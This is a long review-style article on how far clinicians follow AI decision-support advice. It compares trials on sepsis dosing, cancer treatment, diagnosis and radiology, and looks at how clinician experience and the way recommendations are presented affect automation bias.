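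Similar scores could mean that physicians largely adopted GPT-4's answers, or that they combined its ideas with their own and lost some points in doing so. The trial did not record which suggestions they took, so we can't calculate how often they followed GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, which is weak evidence against simple copying, since reading long answers also takes time. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, contrasts this trial with an earlier one in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Median scores in the earlier trial were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same model can therefore help with one kind of decision and make little difference to another.

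### When the AI contradicts a clinical trial

Clinicians choosing a cancer drug usually have evidence from randomised trials, which show how patients did on average, but an AI prediction for the individual patient may favour a different drug. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presented 32 physicians with this conflict. Half were internal medicine residents, and most of the others were training in blood and cancer medicine. In 12 invented scenarios, the physicians chose between two unnamed treatments, "red" and "blue", for patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

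The physicians first saw results from a simulated trial, which always favoured the red treatment for survival. They chose a treatment, saw a simulated model's predictions for that patient, and chose again. They learned how the model had been trained and tested only after the second choice. The model predicted survival and side effects but did not recommend a treatment outright, so any reliance here was on its predictions.

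Many physicians switched from red, the treatment the trial supported, to blue after seeing the model's predictions. When the patient would have qualified for the trial but the model predicted no survival benefit from red, 66% switched. When the model also predicted worse side effects with red, 88% switched. For patients too frail to have qualified, the figures were 56% and 72%. Hussain and colleagues calculated these percentages from all 32 physicians, including any who had chosen blue from the start, so the switch rate as defined earlier would be at least as high.

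The researchers interpret this as a tendency towards automation bias, and physicians did switch before they knew anything about the model's quality. In one scenario, 23 of the 32 switched to blue, and only three changed their choice again after learning that the model's training data had included no similar patients. But the patient in that scenario did not fit the trial either, and the study designated neither source as correct, so the switchers can't be called wrong. The screen also labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the model's predictions "Patient Level", which may have made the model seem more relevant.

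### When patients' results contradict the AI

In two newer experiments, the AI was definitely wrong and physicians had the evidence to find out. For *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited 241 physicians online and analysed the answers of the 223 who passed the attention checks. Each physician saw 60 patients with a fictitious disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classed half of the patients as highly sensitive to a fictitious drug and half as barely sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

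The patients' labels made no difference to recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled barely sensitive | Correct rating |
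|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The ratings are stronger evidence of overreliance than the treatment rates. Physicians gave the ratings after seeing every result, and they still believed that the label mattered. The treatment rates alone would not prove overreliance, because they cover all 60 patients, including the early ones, and a physician who knows nothing else about a patient has good reason to follow the label at first.

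Part of the explanation is that physicians who followed the AI saw less of the evidence against it. In the first experiment, physicians treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, leaving only about three untreated patients for comparison. The physicians could still have noticed that treated patients recovered equally often under both labels. With a real drug, this mistake would harm the patients labelled barely sensitive, who often went without a treatment that worked.

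Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system could be reasonable when the disease is unknown and nobody has said that the AI is experimental. Hussain and colleagues' physicians similarly had to choose between drugs identified only by colour. Participants in both experiments therefore lacked the experience that a doctor would normally use to question the AI. The sepsis clinicians, who had treated many such patients, gave up their own plans much less readily. This suggests that experiments with invented drugs exaggerate reliance, although the tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

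### Wrong advice from an LLM

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports the best-known recent trial of deliberately wrong LLM advice, which concerned diagnosis. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult their usual resources and recommendations from GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

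Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger than the average effect.

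Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this result shows the effect of misinformation, not automation bias. A physician who reads a false statement in a textbook may also make a worse diagnosis, without any bias towards machines. The trial's design partly supports the objection. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, measures automation bias as the difference in scores between the two groups, which would appear whenever physicians believed false information from any source. To isolate the effect of the errors coming from AI, the researchers would have needed a third group who received the same errors from a human colleague or a reference book.

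The trial also had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference combines any harm from the wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. If unaided physicians would have scored 73% on these cases, the wrong advice did no harm beyond failing to help. Jacobs and colleagues' experiment on treatment decisions did have a no-advice baseline, and wrong advice lowered scores below it. But their clinicians got no advice from human sources, so the experiment, like the trial, can't separate automation bias from the effect of misinformation.

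Other experiments have varied the stated source of the advice, with mixed results. The palliative care clinicians in Bruun and colleagues' trial gave identical advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it. Nagendran and colleagues describe an X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which experts felt more confident when the advice carried an AI label but were no more or less accurate. Vinas and colleagues had earlier run their experiments on members of the public without describing the labels as an AI's, and found the same pattern as with physicians. This favours the misinformation account, because people held on to a wrong classification whether or not it was described as an AI's.

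Despite this objection, uncritical acceptance of the AI's advice probably explains part of the trial's result. *Augmentation or erosion?* defines automation bias to include disregarding information that contradicts automated advice. The protocol called for errors that trained doctors should be able to identify, and the physicians had other resources and were free to ignore the AI.

The trial shows that physicians trained in AI can still be misled by wrong LLM advice. It does not show whether the training helped, because all of them had it, or whether they would have trusted a person less. The same group has since tested a remedy in 72 physicians, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

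### The results side by side

| Study | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues | Sepsis doses, written cases | Difference from doses without advice | 90 ml of fluid an hour with AI, 85 ml with explained AI |
| Festor and colleagues | Sepsis doses, simulated ward | Share of AI doses that doctors would stop | 83% of unsafe doses, 29% of safe ones |
| *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* | Direction of sepsis treatment, real records | Full match with the AI | About 42% with advice, 33% without |
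| Jacobs and colleagues | Antidepressant choice, written cases | Score against expert ratings (0 to 1) | 0.357 alone, 0.384 with correct advice, 0.299 with wrong advice |
| Goh and colleagues | Management plans, written cases | Share of available points | 43.0% with GPT-4, 35.7% without |
| Hussain and colleagues | Myeloma treatment, invented data | Share of all physicians switching to blue when the model predicted no survival benefit from red | 56% to 88% in the four scenarios where the model's training data fitted the patient |
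| Vinas and colleagues | Giving a fictitious drug | Share of patients treated, by meaningless AI label | 89% against 56% (effective drug), 78% against 37% (useless drug) |
| Qazi and colleagues | Diagnosis, written cases | Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% with error-free advice, 73.3% with flawed advice |

These results cannot be averaged into a single rate at which clinicians follow AI, because they measure different things. Some are scores or volumes of fluid, which cannot be converted into a follow rate without data on what each clinician did in each case. Even the percentages have different denominators. Festor and colleagues counted recommendations, Hussain and colleagues counted physicians, and Vinas and colleagues counted patients treated. A high figure can be desirable, such as stopping 83% of unsafe doses, or undesirable, such as treating 78% of a group of patients with a useless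 drug. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue more generally that measures such as reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when an AI is useful to clinicians.

The researchers also decided how often the AI would be wrong. A third of the recommendations were bad in the sepsis simulation and the antidepressant experiment. Half were bad in Qazi and colleagues' flawed-advice group, and every label in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues was uninformative. Sivaraman and colleagues chose cases in which the AI departed from usual practice. How often a real tool is wrong or departs from usual practice depends on the software and the hospital's patients, so the average rate at which clinicians followed the AI across these experiments would partly reflect the researchers' choice of cases.

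## Do experienced clinicians rely on AI less?

A hospital's staff range from trainees to senior specialists, so a trial's results may depend on who took part. "Experienced" can mean having many years in practice, specialist skill in the task, or familiarity with AI, and a clinician may have one without the others. A surgeon with 25 years in practice may interpret fewer chest X-rays than a trainee radiologist.

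In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was always right, and compared their accuracy by specialty, years in practice and self-reported knowledge of AI. Radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.2 times those of doctors in internal and emergency medicine, or roughly a 93% chance of being right versus 85% in the researchers' model. Years in practice made no measurable difference. Doctors who said they knew more about AI did somewhat better, but radiologists also reported more knowledge of AI, which may explain the link.

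Because the advice was always right, the radiologists also had the higher follow rate, but they would probably have made more of those diagnoses without the advice.

### The same deference can produce different results

Skilled clinicians make fewer errors that an AI could correct and give more right answers that it could talk them out of, which can make it harder to see how much they defer to it. In the invented example below, two doctors each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is 80% accurate. They respond to disagreement with the AI in the same way, with relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both at 60%, and their errors are independent of the AI's.

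| | Junior doctor | Senior doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers alone | 60 | 90 |
| Errors that the AI could correct | 32 | 8 |
| Errors corrected (60%) | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Right answers that the AI contradicts | 12 | 18 |
| Right answers lost (40%) | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Right answers with AI | 74.4 | 87.6 |
| Follow rate | 80% | 86% |

The junior and senior doctors defer equally, but the junior doctor gains 14 points, while the senior doctor loses 2 and has the higher follow rate. A study that reports only gains or follow rates by seniority therefore can't show which group defers more.

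### Evidence that skill protects

The best-known evidence comes from diagnosis. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, before wrong ones appeared among the other 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

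| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Very experienced radiologists did much better than the others, but they still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI, so the results can't be used to calculate RAIR or RSR.

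Greater skill alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If the very experienced radiologists had started with more right answers and deferred as much as everyone else, they should also have scored clearly higher when the AI's suggestions were right, but they scored only 2.6 points higher than the inexperienced group. They more likely deferred less, unless disagreement over how to classify some mammograms kept everyone's score near 80%.

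A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, including some on which the AI raised a false alarm. Without AI, inexperienced and very experienced readers both rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable. With the false alarm, the figure fell to 23% among inexperienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Since the two groups had the same rate without AI, the difference reflects how much the false alarms swayed them. But each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so one or two unusual readers could account for much of the difference.

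Skin cancer studies mostly report accuracy gains. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) found that the least experienced clinicians gained the most from good AI support. Its 302 participants came from 41 countries, and HealthExec reports that 56% were board-certified dermatologists. More recently, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reported accuracy gains of 17%, 12% and 6% for clinicians of low, medium and high competency. The invented example shows that this pattern could arise even if all clinicians deferred to AI equally.

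*How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of reviews, reports that AI raised the share of cancers detected from 64.6% to 92.5% among generalists and from 84.2% to 86.3% among expert dermatologists. The generalists had more missed cancers to recover, but they also recovered a much larger fraction of them, about four-fifths compared with one-eighth. They also wrongly suspected more harmless lesions, as one would expect if they readily accepted the AI's alarms. These figures suggest that experienced clinicians rely on AI less, but don't prove it, because the cancers the dermatologists still missed may have been harder ones that the AI missed too.

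### Evidence that experience protects little

Tschandl and colleagues' other main result is less comforting. They found that faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level, including experts.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays each, with right advice on six and wrong advice on two. The radiologists followed the wrong advice about 50% of the time and the other doctors about 62%. Among the radiologists, 28% accepted it both times and 28% rejected it both times, compared with 42% and 17% of the other doctors.

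Specialist skill helped, but only by about 12 points. Radiologists scored 40 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other doctors scored 38 points lower, so the advice swayed both groups about equally. The radiologists stayed ahead mostly because they were better at reading X-rays. They rated advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as AI, but this scepticism did not make them more accurate.

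Two cases per doctor are too few to show that some doctors are gullible and others critical. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting wrong advice, then by chance alone a quarter would accept it both times and a quarter would reject it both times, which is close to what happened. This may be why none of the traits the researchers recorded, including years in practice and knowledge of AI, predicted who always followed wrong advice.

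Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) had far more readings per person in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. In the experiment they analysed, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the reference answer on a 0 to 100 scale. AI's effect on individual radiologists' average error ranged from a 1.3-point increase to a 1.4-point decrease. These differences are meaningful because average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

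Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. A model combining the three did no better. The radiologists it predicted would gain more improved by 0.07 points on average, and the rest by 0.09. The accuracy of the AI's estimate mattered far more. When the estimate was more than 80 points off, radiologists' errors grew by almost 17 points.

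Yu and colleagues measured the net change in accuracy, which combines corrected errors with right answers that became wrong, so a radiologist who often follows the AI could have the same net change as one who mostly ignores it. Their results are strong evidence that experience doesn't predict who will benefit from AI, but only weak evidence about who relies on it.

### How chance can make weak clinicians seem to gain

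Yu and colleagues also show how a statistical mistake makes AI appear to help the weakest clinicians most. Suppose a radiologist working alone misjudges an X-ray through bad luck. She will probably do better on the same image with AI, even if she ignores its advice. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If researchers use her unlucky reading both to rate her skill and to calculate her gain, she will look like a weak radiologist whom the AI helped.

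When the researchers deliberately made the mistake of measuring clinicians' skill and their gain from AI on the same patients, poor performance without AI strongly predicted a larger gain. When they used different patients for the two measurements, the association was no longer statistically significant.

The problem affects studies that sort clinicians by their scores in the experiment itself, but not those that sort them by job or years in practice. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes an older mammography analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues that may be affected. With computer aid, the 44 least skilled of the 50 readers detected slightly more of the easier cancers, but the six most skilled readers' detection rate for difficult cancers fell by 14.5 percentage points. Those six may well have had more correct answers that the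 aid could change to wrong ones, but some of them may also just have been lucky when they read without it.

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found that less experienced readers gained more from AI assistance in several studies, but many of the experience groups had only one reader, which adds to the uncertainty.

### Treatment decisions and newer studies

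The most relevant recent study of treatment is *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), in which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 US clinicians to choose antibiotics, diuretics or steroids for written cases of acute respiratory failure. On decisions where nearly all the AI's predictions were wrong, the clinicians' accuracy was 62% without the AI and 50% with it.

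Physicians lost 10 percentage points, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time, lost 18. Physicians probably had more right answers to lose, so greater skill can't easily explain their smaller loss. The most natural explanation is that they deferred to the AI less. But the researchers describe this comparison as exploratory and did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

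Familiarity with AI had a smaller apparent effect. Clinicians who had used a decision support tool at work lost 9 points of accuracy, and those who had not lost 12. Another group used a version that withheld its wrong predictions and notified them that it had done so. In this group, clinicians who had used such tools before returned to their unaided accuracy, while the others stayed about 9 points below theirs. But the clinicians who had used these tools were also older and more likely to be physicians, so familiarity may not be the cause.

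Training in AI doesn't guarantee that physicians will resist flawed advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that such advice misled physicians who had this training.

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* helps separate seniority from specialist skill. Physicians chose treatments for stroke patients with and without an LLM's help. With it, junior specialists went from 67% to 83% correct, and non-specialists from 60% to 85%. Among non-specialists, seniority seems to have made little difference to how much the LLM helped. It multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 4.0 for junior physicians and 3.2 for senior ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Expert specialists showed no significant gain, probably because they already did well.

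Two studies measured how far clinicians moved towards an AI's number, with different results on experience. In Nagendran and colleagues' sepsis experiment, doctors' experience had almost no link with how much the AI influenced the doses they prescribed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that more experienced pathology staff relied on AI less. The 28 participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images alone, then again two weeks later with AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), average reliance was 0.51. It fell by 0.06 with each step up through four experience bands, or about 0.18 between people with under five years' experience and those with over 15.

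This is weaker evidence that experience reduces deference than it looks, because the study counted any change from the first estimate as reliance, even a change away from the AI's answer. Someone who simply gave a different answer two weeks later would appear to rely on the AI, so experienced pathologists may have scored lower partly because their estimates were more consistent. The study also included only two participants with less than five years' experience.

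Chanda and colleagues found that accuracy improved at every level of experience. They did not report RAIR and RSR separately for each level, so their study can't show whether the 20 physicians with at least ten years' experience after residency deferred to AI less than the others.

Newer research somewhat strengthens the evidence that less skilled clinicians defer to AI more, at least when the AI is wrong. It gives little reason to use years in practice as a proxy for skill. The evidence on familiarity with AI is too confounded to support a conclusion.

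### From trial participants to a hospital's staff

A trial with trainees will probably overstate how much good advice would help a mixed staff and how much bad advice would harm it, while a trial with specialists will probably understate both. For example, if emergency and internal medicine doctors read 80% of a hospital's urgent chest X-rays and radiologists read the rest, staff would follow wrong advice about 60% of the time at the rates in Gaube and colleagues' 2021 experiment, compared with the 50% expected from a trial with radiologists alone.

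Researchers can correct for this if they report results by group and the hospital knows who will use the tool. The groups need to be based on skill in the task, because a senior doctor from another specialty may respond much like a junior one. The correction also assumes that volunteers resemble colleagues with the same job who did not take part, which is uncertain. Even the mix of ages among volunteers can be unusual. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, about two-thirds of the radiologists were between 25 and 34.

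Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each clinician's response to the AI on cases that resemble the hospital's own patients, because experience predicts that response poorly. They also found that radiologists who did better without AI usually still did better with it. A trial may therefore be more useful for predicting who will perform best with a tool than who will improve most.

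## Does the way a recommendation is presented change how far it is followed?

Two hospitals can buy the same AI model and present its advice differently. One might show the recommendation without explanation as soon as the doctor opens the record, while the other might wait until the doctor has made a decision, then show the recommendation with a paragraph of reasoning.

Changing how a recommendation is presented can make clinicians more willing to switch to the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong, which raises relative AI reliance (RAIR) and lowers relative self-reliance (RSR). It can also help them tell good advice from bad. Suppose that when the AI contradicts them, clinicians switch to its answer 40% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. A more persuasive screen might raise those figures to 60% and 40%, while a more informative one might change them to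 60% and 10%. The persuasive screen helps only if the AI is usually right, but the informative one helps whether the AI is good or bad. Most experiments that separate these effects concern diagnosis, because researchers have seldom varied how they present treatment advice.

### Explanations

In the sepsis experiments, explanations did not measurably increase the AI's influence or draw significantly more attention when its advice was unsafe. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test with 457 US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's acute respiratory failure. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased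 model.

Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap highlighting the areas of the chest X-ray behind the prediction. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that one biased model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and that its heatmap highlighted low bone density. Another model linked excess weight to heart failure, and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that its heatmap highlighted body fat. A clinician who understood the heatmaps could therefore have seen that the models were using irrelevant information.

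| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, and this could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so heatmaps might help somewhat, but they clearly did not solve the problem. Many clinicians may not have known what to look for, since nearly 67% of them were unaware that a model could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller experiment with a similar result. AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a visual explanation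 raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Jabbour and colleagues suggested that explanations in words might work better than images. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this with text from an LLM in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, before and after seeing an AI prediction. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images.

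| What lay users saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With LLM explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Compared with the bare prediction, the LLM's text increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice by about half. It made the AI more persuasive without helping people judge its advice. Similarly, people switched to CORA's answers more often when citations appeared to support them, whether the answers were right or wrong. Lay users still gained most overall with the LLM's text (7.7 points, versus 4.8 with the bare prediction), but only because the AI was usually right. If the effects in the table stayed the same, the bare prediction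 would do better once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

The result for clinicians was different. In a separate experiment, 153 primary care physicians gave up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by about 25.8 percentage points when they saw the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7 points when they also saw an LLM explanation. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes clinicians as performing best with the prediction alone, but the difference between the two gains was well within the margin of error.

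Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, but Xu and colleagues' interpretation of this as resilience seems too strong. The physicians were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also look as resilient as one who ignored the AI. The researchers found that 320 medical students doing the same task were more likely than physicians to be right only when the AI was right. Physicians' greater skill could also explain this difference, because a skilled physician is more likely to be right when the AI is wrong.

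The LLM explanations seemed to improve the physicians' sense of when they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could be useful on a ward if unsure doctors ask a colleague, but the experiment did not test that.

### Different kinds of LLM explanation

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases. A control group worked without an LLM. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a plain diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more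 accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

The researchers credit the reasoning with helping radiologists to identify the LLM's errors. Their follow rates give only limited support for this:

| Format | Follow rate when the diagnosis was right | Follow rate when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (top diagnosis) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

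Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. They followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often with step-by-step reasoning, and they also saw more of them, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the LLM was right. But it had no significant advantage in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, although an LLM also had less room to help in those cases.

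The list of five diagnoses is more worrying because radiologists often accepted its top diagnosis when it was wrong, even though the format resembles the way doctors are taught to reason. A list may seem to cover every possibility. However, each format had only four to seven cases with wrong advice, and these cases differed between formats, so a few difficult ones could have inflated the gap.

Some newer systems also show the tools they used, such as a calculator or a search of treatment guidelines. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians rank answers from OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools and the older GPT-4o. On 115 treatment questions, the physicians ranked o3 with tools first 52% of the time, compared with 30% for o3 without tools and 17% for GPT-4o. They sometimes preferred the tool-using version's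 answer when it was wrong, but because they had to rank one answer first, they may just have considered it the least bad. The study measured only stated preference, since the physicians never made a decision of their own that the AI could have changed.

### Before or after the clinician's own answer

Asking clinicians to decide before they see the advice is a common proposal for preventing overreliance. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared answering before seeing the AI's analysis with seeing the analysis first, among 70 US physicians diagnosing written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first, using conventional resources, averaged 75% initially and 82% after consulting the AI.

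The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. This is some evidence for showing the AI's advice first, but it comes from one part of the scoring scheme in an exploratory trial. The researchers also didn't plant errors in the advice, so the trial can't show which order protects better against wrong advice.

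The order also changed the advice. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and GPT-4's analysis often echoed them, even though it was instructed to work independently. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the second-opinion cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases. A second opinion that repeats the physician's own answer is of little use, and the physician's agreement with it would be a misleading sign of reliance. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer.

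In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw it only after giving provisional answers. The first group reported 71% of the findings that the AI flagged, and the second reported 65%. Nearly all of the difference came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

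For the findings on which experts were most likely to agree, the AI-first group was more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Showing the AI first seems to have increased reliance without improving judgement, although a study of 19 people can't establish such small differences. Those who answered first changed only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. They may have evaluated the advice carefully and rejected it, or they may not have wanted to reopen a decision. In the second case, answering first would be a poor safeguard, because people would reject good advice along with bad.

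Xu and colleagues also varied the order, but let the AI-first group reconsider each answer with the AI's output hidden. Final accuracy was about the same for both orders, among both physicians and the public. The chance to reconsider may therefore matter as much as the order.

### Instructions and flags

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, changed only the wording of the advice. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police, and were to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The choice resembles decisions that hospital staff make about restraints or security guards, though it is not strictly a decision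 about medical treatment.

Some participants saw an instruction from the model, such as to call for police help. Others saw a flag for risk of violence, or no flag if the model would have recommended medical help. The advice came from either an unbiased model or one trained to suggest the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. The table shows how much the AI's suggestion multiplied the odds of calling the police, where 1 means no influence.

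| | Instruction | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

At these odds ratios, if 30% of clinicians would call the police when the AI did not suggest it, an instruction from the biased model would raise that to about 55%, while its flag would leave it near 30%. The wording also affected fairness. Clinicians showed no detectable bias without AI, but with instructions from the biased model, their odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men. With flags, there was no significant difference.

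Flags clearly reduced reliance overall, but it is less certain whether they also improved judgement. Clinicians still responded to flags from the unbiased model but not to those from the biased one, which suggests they could tell good advice from bad. But these results came from separate groups of about 80 clinicians, and the confidence intervals overlap. The biased model also suggested calling the police more often, and clinicians may have discounted it for that reason. Among non-experts, flags from either model had little influence, so using flags to prevent harm from a bad model would also have lost the benefit of a good one.

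Avoiding instructions doesn't guarantee low reliance, since most of Hussain and colleagues' physicians switched cancer treatments after seeing predictions alone.

A flag itself can also make clinicians much more likely to report a finding. Fogliato and colleagues' screen showed the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage, with a red triangle from 60% upwards. In the AI-first group, radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it, although the AI's confidence in them was almost the same. The researchers estimated that the triangle alone raised the reporting rate by 24 percentage points in this group and by 11 in the group that answered first. A manufacturer that moves an alert threshold therefore changes how clinicians use the tool, even if the model stays the same.

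### Warnings about particular answers

A warning could improve judgement directly if it appeared mainly when the AI was wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026) reports a randomised trial of this idea by Qazi and colleagues. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw a two-part nudge. The first part stated ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set expectations. The second part rated each recommendation with a number and a traffic-light colour, a scheme clinics in Kenya have also used for AI alerts. Each rating was the average of scores from three LLMs of different families.

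Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract gives this result only for all six cases together, so it is unclear how much the nudge helped when the advice was wrong, or whether it made physicians reject correct advice. Both matter because half the recommendations were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept.

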